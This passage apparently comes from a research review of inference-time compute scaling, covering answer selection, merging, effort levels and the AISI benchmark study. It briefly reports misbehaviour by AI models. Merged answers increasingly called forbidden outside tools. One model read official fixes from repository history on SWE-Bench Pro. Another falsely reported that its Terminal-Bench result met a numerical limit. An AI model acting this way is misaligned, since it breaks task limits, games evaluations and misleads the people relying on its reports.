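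All of these tasks had an answer key or hidden tests. The judge never saw them, but the researchers used them to identify the pairs it misranked. The only check on a larger model had a similar result. With eight attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection levelled off about 9 points below pass@8, and the variance again fell while the bias stayed flat. A policy memo has no answer key, so nobody could measure the bias this way, and users couldn't tell whether a consistent judge was also correct.

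### Charging selection to the budget

Money spent on a judge could instead buy more attempts or a better model. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SELF-POT, a benchmark that counts every call against the budget, including calls for selection. Five low-priced models worked on 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 tasks in simulated apps and 30 command-line tasks.

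With twice the compute budget of a single answer, each of five models wrote two programs per programming problem, and the system kept the one that passed more of the problem's public examples (sample inputs and outputs). The chosen program was then graded on separate hidden tests. With four times the budget, the model wrote three programs, read them all and chose one itself. Choosing by public examples raised the success rate by an average of 6.2 points over a single attempt. Across the five models, it solved 31 problems that the single attempts had failed and lost none that they had solved. Letting the model choose lowered the success rate by 8.6 points, despite the larger budget.

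To find out why, Yang and colleagues kept the three programs from each run and applied other selection rules to them. There were 500 cases, 100 problems for each of five models:

| How the system chose | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, nothing to choose | 419 |
| The model's own choice among three programs | 376 |
| The same, but keeping the first non-empty program if the model returned no usable choice | 437 |
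| The program that passed the most public examples | 453 |
| A perfect choice among the three | 457 |

Choosing by the public examples produced 77 more correct submissions than letting the model choose. A fallback rule of submitting any program when the judging step failed would have been enough to gain 61 of those. The other 16 are a better measure of what the check contributed. They come from the 98 cases in which the three programs included both right and wrong ones. In those cases, choosing by the public examples was correct 94 times, compared with 78 for the model with the fallback rule. The model also had the public examples and could run programs on them, so a lack of information doesn't explain the difference. Using the examples directly also cut the cost by 12 to 49 percent, depending on the model.

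This experiment is good evidence for the weak form of the claim because only the selection rule changes. But with only three candidates per problem, it can't show how the advantage would grow with the compute budget.

The mathematics problems had no public examples. The model's own choice, with the fallback, gave 186 correct answers in 292 cases and a three-way vote gave 182, a difference that could easily be chance. The vote cost 12 to 21 percent less. Some models had trouble selecting the right answer. Qwen3-Next wrote a correct answer to 38 of the 60 problems but submitted a correct answer to only 30, because it chose a wrong one for the other eight.

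In the simulated apps and at the command line, an agent's actions change its surroundings, so the models drafted several plans and carried out only one. Average success fell by more than 4 points in the apps and didn't change at the command line. These results are weak evidence about choosing between plans, because many runs broke down before the agent started to act. With MiniMax M2.5, this happened in as many as 159 of 160 app tasks.

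Even where extra attempts helped, a stronger model was often better value. On mathematics, sampling three answers and adding a judging step raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 46 to 52 out of 60, at 17.6 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with a single attempt at each problem, at 10.3 cents per problem. At DeepSeek's off-peak rates, which are about half as high, its run would have cost less than Opus's.

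When a programming task comes without examples, a system can't choose an answer by vote, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) instead scores each attempt by how the model's confidence changes during its reasoning, and favours attempts that show exploration. This method beat earlier selection methods by clear margins on such tasks. The scores depend only on the model's own confidence, so this is another case of improvement without an external check.

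### Choosing and merging open-ended answers

Thomson Reuters compared several ways of using the same number of tokens on open-ended questions. The main figures come from a companion study by Romano, Raj, Parker and Giofré, which separates producing candidate answers from turning them into one answer. The best candidate kept improving as compute grew. The gap between the average candidate and the best one is the headroom, which is how much a good selection method could gain. If the average candidate scores 60 and the best one 80, the headroom is 20 points.

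Choosing with a reward model recovered about 15 percent of the headroom, or 3 points in this example. The reward models' scores correlated only weakly with true quality. If scores and quality both follow bell curves, the share of the headroom recovered equals the correlation between scores and quality regardless of pool size, so 15 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15. Using reward models to guide the search step by step gave worse results because the candidates became too similar.

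It worked better to have the model read several candidates and write a new answer that draws on all of them. This merging recovered about 40 percent of the headroom, or 8 points in the example. The model doesn't have to identify the best memo, because it can combine the traffic forecast from one with the discussion of exemptions from another, and the result may be better than either.

Generating three candidate answers and merging them with a fourth call raised the larger Thomson model's scores by 1.4 to 8.8 points on the benchmarks that Thomson Reuters reports. Its score rose from 44.0 to 52.8 on a tax benchmark and from 73.4 to 78.6 on a legal research benchmark, both run by an outside firm, Vals AI. Going from four calls to eight brought no further gain on four of the five groups of tests where the company tried it. Merging also helped less when the model was already trained for the domain,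 adding an average of 6.1 points to the general model from which Thomson was developed and 2.0 to Thomson itself. A single answer from Thomson scored slightly higher than a merged answer from the general model, at about a quarter of the inference cost.

Merging can also spread mistakes. Buvanesh and colleagues tested a method that merges random subsets of a pool over ten rounds. Increasing the pool from 8 to 128 programs used about 16 times as much compute and lowered accuracy by 6 points. On one problem, the share of answers that tried to call outside tools, which the task did not allow, rose from 5.8 percent initially to 40 percent after repeated merging. When SCORPIO removed the lower-scoring half of the pool before each merge, such answers almost disappeared and accuracy on the problem rose from 40 to 87 percent. So large-scale merging still depends on some ability to tell good candidates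 from bad ones.

Ahmed and Elafifi tried to find out why the answers in their open-ended pools were nearly identical by measuring what share of a model's answers to a prompt fell into the largest group with the same meaning. The median was 97 percent for their main model, which had been trained to follow instructions, and 38 percent for the version before that training. A larger instruction-trained model was at 100 percent on a small sample of prompts. This suggests that the training narrows the range of answers, but it also makes the model more competent, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

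More randomness did not help. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of each word is, lowered the quality of a single answer by 0.81 points on a ten-point scale. Voting over the more varied answers recovered only about 0.17 points.

These results seem to conflict with the steady improvement that Thomson Reuters found in its best candidates. One explanation is that the tasks differed. Ahmed and Elafifi used very small models and general prompts, and they measured meaning with a program whose scores also depend on the form of a text. Two long legal analyses may reach the same conclusion in similar words but cover different exceptions. The other possibility is that part of the improvement in the best candidate comes from the grader.

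*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) shows the benefit of checking open-ended work at intermediate stages. Models described a dataset, drew charts from it and wrote a short interpretation of each chart, and an LLM judge scored the finished reports from 0 to 100. In the baseline, every description led to several charts and every chart to several interpretations. In the improved version, other LLM judges discarded the weakest candidates after each stage, and the system used the model calls this saved for new runs, so the total number of calls stayed the same.

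Discarding 60 percent at each stage raised the average score from 61.64 to 65.86 and reduced the spread by 39 percent. Discarding at random lowered the average, so the judges' selections must have been informative, at least by the final judge's standard. At 80 percent, the average fell again, probably because the judges sometimes removed work that the final judge would have rated highly.

The improvement came from removing poor reports. The highest scores barely changed, so a user who reads only the top report would gain little. Because the budget was fixed, the experiment shows a better way to use compute but not whether more compute would help.

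### How the grader affects the result

In mathematics, an answer key determines which candidates are correct. For a policy memo, experiments usually define the "best candidate" as the one that an LLM judge or a rubric scored highest, so they can show room for improvement where none exists.

If a grader scores equally good memos with random variation that has a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 7 points above the average among 8 memos and about 12 points above it among 64. The best candidate would seem to improve with compute, and every selection method would seem to fail, even though no memo was better than another.

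The memos in a real pool do differ in quality, but the grader's errors still inflate the headroom. If those errors vary as much as true quality does, an expert who always picked the truly best memo would appear to recover only 71 percent of the headroom. If they vary three times as much, the figure drops to 32 percent. The reward models' 15 percent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the grader was.

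The gain from merging is less affected by this problem because nobody picks the merged answer for its high score. Still, a grader can consistently favour qualities that merging tends to produce. A rubric that rewards each point covered will favour an answer that combines points from three candidates, even if it is too long to be useful. The overall score on Thomson Reuters' own research benchmark leaves out conciseness, although experts criticised every tested model for lacking it. Longer interpretations also scored higher in the study of data reports, so Gan and colleagues repeated the experiment separately for short and long texts. Discarding weak candidates helped at every length.

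Results are also hard to interpret when the same kind of score both guides the search and measures its success. Li and colleagues used a reward model to direct their two-stage search and total reward as their main measure. This fairly tests how efficiently a search finds high scores, but it can't show whether the answers are better. Gan and colleagues compared their final judge with four experienced annotators, and it ranked pairs of reports the same way they did about 78 percent of the time. That comparison used GPT-4o as the judge, but in the main experiment a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, both discarded candidates and scored the reports.

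Graders vary widely in quality. On legal questions, Thomson Reuters found a correlation of 0.35 between an LLM judge's single overall score and the ratings of four legal experts. The correlation was 0.78 for a method that checks an answer point by point against a reference answer.

A grader can agree well with people overall and still be unable to separate the best candidates. Ahmed and Elafifi scored 100 answers without seeing the judge's scores, and their average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.79, slightly higher than the 0.73 correlation between their own ratings. But they had chosen answers from across the range of quality, and telling a good answer from a terrible one is much easier than telling two good ones apart. Gan's annotators could hardly distinguish the highest-scoring reports. Either these reports were equally good or their differences were too subtle for experienced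 people to see, and either way a choice among them would have been close to arbitrary.

The gaps that Brown and Buvanesh measured can't be artefacts of this kind, because answer keys and tests identified the correct candidates. For open-ended work, researchers can remove the part of a gap that comes from random grading errors by picking the best candidate with one set of scores and having a different grader, or experts, score it again. For the equally good memos above, the apparent lead of 7 or 12 points would disappear in the second grading. The effect of any bias both graders share, such as a preference for longer answers, would remain.

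## Experiments that only let the model think longer

A simpler experiment gives the model one attempt at a question, so nothing has to choose among answers, and changes only how long the model may think before answering. The model has no tools and receives no feedback, so any gain in accuracy must come from better use of the question and of what the model learned in training.

This design leaves out much of what makes long runs useful in practice. An agent that runs its code will find out if the code crashes, but a model that only thinks may never notice the bug. The design also removes checks only at inference. Most models that think at length learned to do so through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass a check.

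An early example, *s1* (2025), plotted accuracy against thinking tokens, which a model writes before its visible answer. On one set of competition problems, accuracy reached 57 percent at about 7,300 tokens. With every method compared, accuracy eventually levelled off or the model reached a technical limit, such as the amount of text it could handle.

Many newer studies vary the effort setting instead. As *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) points out, a higher setting produces a new run, which may take a different approach from the start, rather than extending the same line of reasoning. Some companies implement the setting by training the model with penalties for length, and others by cutting off its reasoning at a limit. Neither method guarantees that the model does better on a particular question at a higher setting.

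### Higher effort on questions with one answer

The clearest recent evidence comes from two parts of *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* in which models answered in a single call, without tools. One used 30 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, with ten attempts each. The other used the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, with four attempts each. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct for four of the eight models:

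| Model | AIME: thinking off | AIME: low | AIME: highest tested | GPQA: thinking off | GPQA: low | GPQA: highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 82.4 | 91.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 96.7 | 64.0 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 97.3 | 81.8 | 78.8 | 90.0 |
| Inkling | 25.7 | 77.7 | 94.3 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 87.9 |

These gains apply to a user who receives one answer, and they required no external check. Like the gains from voting, they contradict the strong form of the claim. On AIME, seven of the eight models scored higher at their highest thinking setting than at their lowest. The exception, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 96.3 to 95.3 percent.

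A model's average score can rise even as it stops solving some questions. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA, it solved 16 more questions overall, but it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low effort. Chance alone can produce such losses, so they needn't mean that the extra thinking did harm. If a model has a 25 percent chance of solving a question on each attempt at both settings, and makes four attempts at each, then about 22 percent of the time it will solve the question at least once at the first setting and never at the second. In repeated runs by software agents, such losses occurred about as often as expected by chance.

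Experiments without tools are useful because higher effort can also bring in outside information when a model has tools. GPT-5.6-sol solved 61.4 percent of 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro at low effort and 77.3 percent at the highest setting tested. But some projects' history still contained the official fix, and the model read it on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at the highest. With the history removed and internet access restricted, it solved 59.1 percent at both settings. Most of the other models still gained from higher effort under these conditions.

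### Which kinds of task gain most

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, placed models and effort levels on a single scale. Their benchmark has 820 original problems that combine several kinds of reasoning but need little specialist knowledge. In one, a historian asks where a meeting took place, according to a letter dated 1955. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, which did not exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. LLM judges score the answers against a reference answer or a rubric, and the scores fit this model:

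log(score / (1 − score)) = a(θ − b) + γ + noise

Here θ is a model's ability at one effort level, b is the problem's difficulty, a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones, and γ is the judge's leniency. Each combination of model and effort level counts as a separate test-taker, so the effects of raising effort and changing models are measured on the same scale. If a model scores 50 percent on a problem with a = 1, increasing θ by 0.6 would raise its score to about 65 percent.

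Going from low to high effort raised θ by 0.92 for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 0.62 for GPT 5.4. Gains of this size are comparable to the difference between two frontier models. For GPT 5.4 Pro, going from high to extra-high effort added only 0.01, well within the margin of error. The average gain also depended on the type of problem:

| Type of problem | Gain in θ, low to medium | Gain in θ, medium to high |
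|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Constraints, such as a required format | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12–0.13 |

World knowledge also gained only 0.12 to 0.13 at the higher step. A step in effort does not use the same number of tokens in every model, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across the table. Patel and colleagues kept each provider's default tool settings, so some runs may have used tools.

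Logical and quantitative problems often state the conditions that a correct answer must meet, so a model can test a candidate answer just by thinking. When it half-remembers a name, it has less to check the name against. This difference fits the weak form of the claim, provided that a model's own checks count. The constraint problems fit less well. A model can easily check whether a reply follows a required format, yet performance on these problems improved least at the lower step, perhaps because they were among the easiest and left less room for improvement.

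### Cognitive biases and longer thinking

All of these questions have reference answers or rubrics. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested judgement calls instead, with 30 short management scenarios covering six biases known from human psychology. Each scenario has a neutral version and one with an irrelevant feature, such as a number that might pull an estimate towards it. The bias score is the difference between the model's answers to the two versions, as a fraction of the answer scale. It is positive if the model's answer shifts in the same direction as people's answers do.

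The seven models came from four families. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 ran with thinking on and off. Thinking can't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 or the thinking version of Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with related models that don't think, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. The effect size below is the average shift divided by its standard deviation across models, budgets and scenarios.

| Bias | Usual pattern in people | Average shift | Effect size |
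|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A number in the question pulls the estimate towards it | +0.16 | +1.89 |
| Framing | Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss changes the choice | −0.34 | −2.35 |
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than equal gains | −0.59 | −0.88 |
| Confirmation | Evidence for an existing belief counts for more | −0.14 | −0.65 |
| Escalation | Past investment keeps a failing project going | −0.07 | −0.68 |
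| Availability | Examples that come to mind easily count for too much | −0.04 | −0.42 |

Only the anchoring and framing effects were statistically reliable. The anchoring effect was about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale, and framing ran opposite to the human pattern. Thinking did not reduce the biases. Ignoring direction, the average shift was 0.031 larger in models that think than in their non-thinking counterparts, with a 95 percent interval from −0.010 to 0.074. The shift did not reliably shrink in any model as the model thought more.

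This is weak evidence that thinking has no effect, because the study used only five scenarios per bias and changing the token limit often barely changed how much a model thought. Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens under all three, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Only Claude's thinking clearly increased with the limit, from zero to an average of 620 tokens, and its biases stayed about the same.

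Telling the models to restate every number before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A model given only the version with the anchor can't compare its answer with the one it would have given otherwise. A user could make that comparison by asking the question with and without the anchor.

### Reaching the right answer and then leaving it

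Longer thinking also gives a model more chances to abandon a correct answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) divided models' reasoning into steps and made the models answer after each one. In one example, a model correctly worked out that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

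Most of the models tested work with images, but two language-only models behaved similarly. Qwen3 answered 25.0 percent of AIME 2025 problems correctly without thinking and 58.3 percent with its normal thinking. If it had stopped at its first correct answer each time, it would have scored 91.7 percent. On GPQA the three figures were 37.0, 55.8 and 77.9 percent. Thinking helped considerably, even though on a third of the AIME problems the model reached the correct answer but then gave a wrong one.

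Choosing the best place to stop requires the answer key, so the highest figure is a form of coverage within a single attempt. Luck inflates it on GPQA, where each question has four options and a model that keeps changing its answer will often reach the right one by chance. Luck matters much less on AIME, where answers range from 0 to 999.

A stopping rule that did not use the answer key did not produce this gain. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped the image models once an answer had stayed the same for two steps, the reasoning became 70 percent shorter, but accuracy fell from 66.5 to 63.2 percent. An answer that stays the same can still be wrong, just as the most common answer in a vote can be. Models are also poor at deciding where thinking is worthwhile. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models one budget for a whole exam, and they mostly worked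 through the questions in order and took little account of how many points each was worth.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) had earlier introduced tasks on which longer thinking lowers accuracy. One tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without thinking, but it was right only about 85 to 90 percent of the time with the longest thinking. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more thinking, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

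Some of the largest declines appeared in comparisons of several answers to the same question. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was about 70 percent in its shortest answers and 30 percent in its longest. This does not prove that length caused the errors, because a model may also write more when it is confused. The result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence because its accuracy also fell with longer reasoning when Gema and colleagues set the budget themselves.

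These tasks were designed to mislead, and standard arithmetic benchmarks showed no such decline. The models are also more than a year old, though newer ones can still get worse with more thinking. On *CaveBench* (2026), which asks about physical apparatus shown in images, higher effort raised one model's score from 59.5 to 74.0 percent and lowered another's from 15.5 to 8.0 percent.

Anyone can check that an apple and an orange make two fruits. But more thinking is not guaranteed to help even with an answer this easy to check, at least when the model never checks it or checks it badly.

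### Recalling facts without a verifier

Factual recall is the best counterexample to the strong form of the claim. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that thinking recovers many facts that models can't recall directly, even though a simple fact offers little to reason about and a model without a search tool can't look it up.

The team, from Google Research and the Technion, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without thinking. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right in either test. To count as known, a fact had to pass the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions without the passage. Two questions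 followed the direction of the original text, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not directly recall a quarter to a third of them. In models built for thinking, turning thinking on recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20 percent of those that the tests had not found in storage. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini-3-Pro, recall improved by 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones. For GPT-5, it improved by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

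There are three plausible explanations for why thinking helps. It might vary the answers, so that one is more likely to be right by chance. But the models built for thinking gave correct answers more consistently when they used it, which counts against this explanation. Thinking might also let a model infer the answer from other facts, but these questions require no chain of inference. Calderon and colleagues therefore conclude that thinking mainly helps the model recall what it has stored.

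Models recall a fact more easily in a context like the one in which they learned it. While thinking, a model can supply some of that context by writing down related facts, such as where a band came from and when it formed. The extra tokens also give it more computation before it must answer. Neither process requires checking candidate answers.

In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for most models, so models can often recognise an answer that they fail to produce. This ability may also help a model that thinks of several names to choose among them, though the experiment doesn't show that it does.

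The experiment compares thinking with no thinking, so it doesn't show whether longer thinking would keep recovering facts. A short period of thinking might recover most of the facts that thinking can recover, which may explain why world knowledge gained little at GIM's higher step.

### Whether self-checking counts as verification

A model that substitutes its solution back into the original equation is checking its answer, but the check is not external. Counting it as external would defend the strong form of the claim but make it nearly impossible to test, because any gain from longer thinking could then be attributed to a check hidden in the reasoning.

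A model that is only given longer to think can still check its own work, but the quality of those checks varies. Substituting a solution into an equation can expose an error made in solving it, whereas rereading a memo often relies on the same assumptions that produced it. Repetition removes inconsistent errors more easily than consistent ones, as Buvanesh and colleagues found for models that judge their own answers.

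More self-checking does not reliably improve results. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* compared agents' steps at low and high effort on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro tasks. All eight models checked their work more at high effort, including on tasks they failed at both settings. On one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest setting reported that its result met a numerical limit, but the result failed the task's test of that limit. The low-effort run passed.

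The results on thinking alone support only the weak form, and only in part. None of these experiments varies the quality of a self-check while keeping the task and model the same. The results fit at least as well with the idea that thinking helps when the question and the model's memory together contain the information needed to answer. For the council, more thinking might help a model recall how similar charges worked in other cities or catch an arithmetic error in the revenue forecast. It can't help the model predict how this city's drivers will respond if neither the prompt nor the model's training contains that information.

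## The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of seven benchmarks

Few experiments vary how answers are checked while keeping the model and task the same. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI did this in June 2026 on benchmarks ranging from software repair to medical advice. They ran the same models through the same agent program at very large budgets, with and without truthful feedback on each answer. AISI drew on these results when it stated that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work.

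The study covers three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Test suites grade the command-line tasks in TerminalBench and the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. A program checks the answers to FrontierMath's expert-level mathematics problems. On these benchmarks the models could run commands and Python code. They had no tools for Humanity's Last Exam or for HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations. GPT-4o-mini, a small and rather old model, graded both, using reference answers for the exam questions and physicians' rubrics for the conversations. McFadyen and colleagues left out the exam's multiple-choice questions because a model with many tries could guess the answers.

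Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the program replaced the earlier part with the model's summary of it, a technique called context compaction, so that the attempt could continue. A model could submit up to 999 answers. After each one, it received a prompt to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach.

On HealthBench, the oracle feedback was the number of points earned out of those possible. On the other benchmarks, the model learned only whether its answer was right. An attempt with feedback ended at the first fully correct answer. In both conditions, an attempt also ended if the budget ran out or if GPT-4o-mini judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent. Every model made five attempts at each task in each condition. The last two of the seven benchmarks are sets of hacking tasks. AISI had collected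 those results separately, with a partly different group of models and only with feedback.

McFadyen and colleagues plotted scores against the number of tokens used. They scored each attempt as zero until it reached its highest-scoring answer and gave it that answer's score from then on, so the curves can level off but never fall.

### Gains from larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores on each benchmark at the upper end of the usual published budgets with scores at the full budget. The table shows the gain averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions, with the spread after the ±. The last column shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

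| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 |
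| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.03 |

(HealthBench gains are in the benchmark's own points, the others in percentage points.)

The total gains are not comparable, because the budget grew about 600-fold on HealthBench and by little more than a third on TerminalBench. For each doubling of the budget, scores rose almost as much on TerminalBench as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at ten million tokens. HealthBench was the only benchmark on which every model had levelled off. On the other three, some models had levelled off by the full budget and others were still improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving.

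The usual token budgets for the software benchmarks are estimates, because their leaderboards limit time or turns instead of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues worked out how many tokens their own runs had used by those limits and measured the gain from the most generous limit. On TerminalBench that limit is 3.3 hours, although half the tasks allow 15 minutes or less.

AISI's blog post summarising the study reports a gain of about 25 percent on the same two software benchmarks. This seems to conflict with the study's results, mostly because the post counts from one million tokens instead of 7.3 or 16 million. The 25 percent is also probably a relative increase. For Humanity's Last Exam, AISI reports a gain of about 22 percent between one and five million tokens, but the average gain over the whole range from 64,000 to five million is only 11.9 points. The curves never fall, so the gain over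 part of the range can't exceed the gain over all of it, which means the 22 percent can't be percentage points. The models solved about two thirds of the software tasks at full budget, so a relative increase of 25 percent would be about 13 points. Extra compute did help on software, but on SWE-Bench Pro nearly all of the gain came before 16 million tokens.

The FrontierMath result is fragile because it rests on only twelve tasks. Each task counts for 8.3 points, and the average gain is less than one and a half tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that the newer models may have seen these public problems in training.

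A higher token limit matters only for attempts that come near it, and few did. On SWE-Bench Pro, 0.3 percent of attempts with feedback and 7.9 percent of those without used up their budget. On HealthBench the figures were 0.5 percent and zero. Almost all the other unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers. Because the models almost never spent ten million tokens on a HealthBench question, the result doesn't show that doing so would be useless. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of attempts without feedback ran out of tokens.

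### What truthful feedback added

Models succeeded more often on every benchmark when they submitted more answers, even without feedback. The next table shows how much the success rate rose from a model's first answer to the best of all its answers. HealthBench answers are not simply right or wrong, so an answer counted as a success if it reached a threshold score.

| Benchmark | Increase without feedback | Increase with feedback | Significant effect of feedback on success |
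|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | Yes |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | No |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | No |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | No |

On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback on whether an answer was right roughly doubled the odds of eventual success. Without it, 98 percent of attempts ended with the model repeating itself, often on a wrong answer. When the model learned that an answer was wrong, it often went on to find the right one. Feedback would have added nothing if models always knew when they were right, because they would have kept searching after a wrong answer and stopped after a correct one, but they were far from doing so.

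However, part of that gain comes from a kind of guessing. Each "incorrect" rules out one candidate, so a model with several plausible answers can work through the list. With feedback, models needed 13 submissions to achieve 90 percent of the gain, and most of these were short attempts. The experiment also counts any correct answer, even one that the model later abandons. It therefore measures whether feedback keeps a model searching, but provides little evidence of whether the model recognises a correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues add that such feedback is realistic mainly where a program, a formal proof or a tool can supply it.

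The feedback was also sometimes wrong, because the exam's answer key contains errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) checked 99 physics questions and found 16 reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. When the key is wrong, the program rejects the right answer, and a model that keeps trying may get credit for matching the wrong one. Nobody has measured how much this contributed to the 25.2 points.

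On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback may have added little because the models could already test their work by running code. This would fit the common explanation, but the evidence from FrontierMath is weak. With only twelve tasks, the 95 percent interval for the effect of feedback runs from about 30 percent lower odds of success to 33 percent higher, so the comparison could easily have missed a useful effect. TerminalBench, with 86 tasks, gives a narrower interval, from 14 percent lower odds to 20 percent higher. Feedback did seem to shorten the search on TerminalBench, where the models achieved 90 percent of their gain by the fifth submission with feedback and by the fourteenth without it.

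Studies that ask models for their confidence also find that models often misjudge their own answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98 percent confidence but was right about 82 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5's confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. The gap can be much wider on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model estimated its chance of resolving each one at 62 percent on average, but resolved only 10 percent. Its estimates still tended to be higher for the conjectures it resolved, so a model like this could use its confidence to decide which problem to try first, but would be badly wrong about when it had finished.

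More compute may improve these estimates somewhat. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that higher reasoning effort generally brought their stated confidence closer to their accuracy, though newer models were not always better than older ones.

### HealthBench as a test of inference scaling

HealthBench looks at first like the clearest case of a task where compute doesn't help. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Yet repeated submission raised their success rate by 14.2 points on average, and dividing the budget among ten independent attempts raised it much further:

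| Benchmark | One long attempt | At least one success in ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

The total budget is the same in both columns. On HealthBench, ten attempts did better than one once the total budget reached about 23,000 tokens, or 2,300 per attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts needed a total of at least 23 million tokens to do better than one, because each attempt requires a lot of work before it can succeed.

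The flat curve is compatible with the gain from resubmission. The models achieved 90 percent of that gain within three submissions, probably before the 16,000 tokens at which the curve starts. A second or third answer to a medical question can help, but later answers added little.

The models also failed to keep their best answers. McFadyen and colleagues rescored the attempts without feedback, counting only the first or only the last answer. The success rate fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it. The drops fit a failure of selection, in which the model writes a good answer but doesn't deliver it. The prompt may have made this worse by inviting a different approach after every answer, including the good ones.

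This kind of failure might be fixable without outside information. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

But the rise from 50.1 to 78.4 percent probably exaggerates how much a perfect selector could gain. McFadyen and colleagues set the threshold for success at 0.38 on HealthBench's scale, the median of the best scores from all attempts. This choice guarantees that about half of single attempts succeed. It also means that raising a score from 0.37 to 0.39 turns a failure into a success, although a patient would hardly notice the difference.

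*Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found much less to gain from picking the best of several answers. When the open model Kimi-K2.6 answered HealthBench questions several times, the best score was close to the average. Both results can be right if many answers score close to the threshold, though the models and graders also differed.

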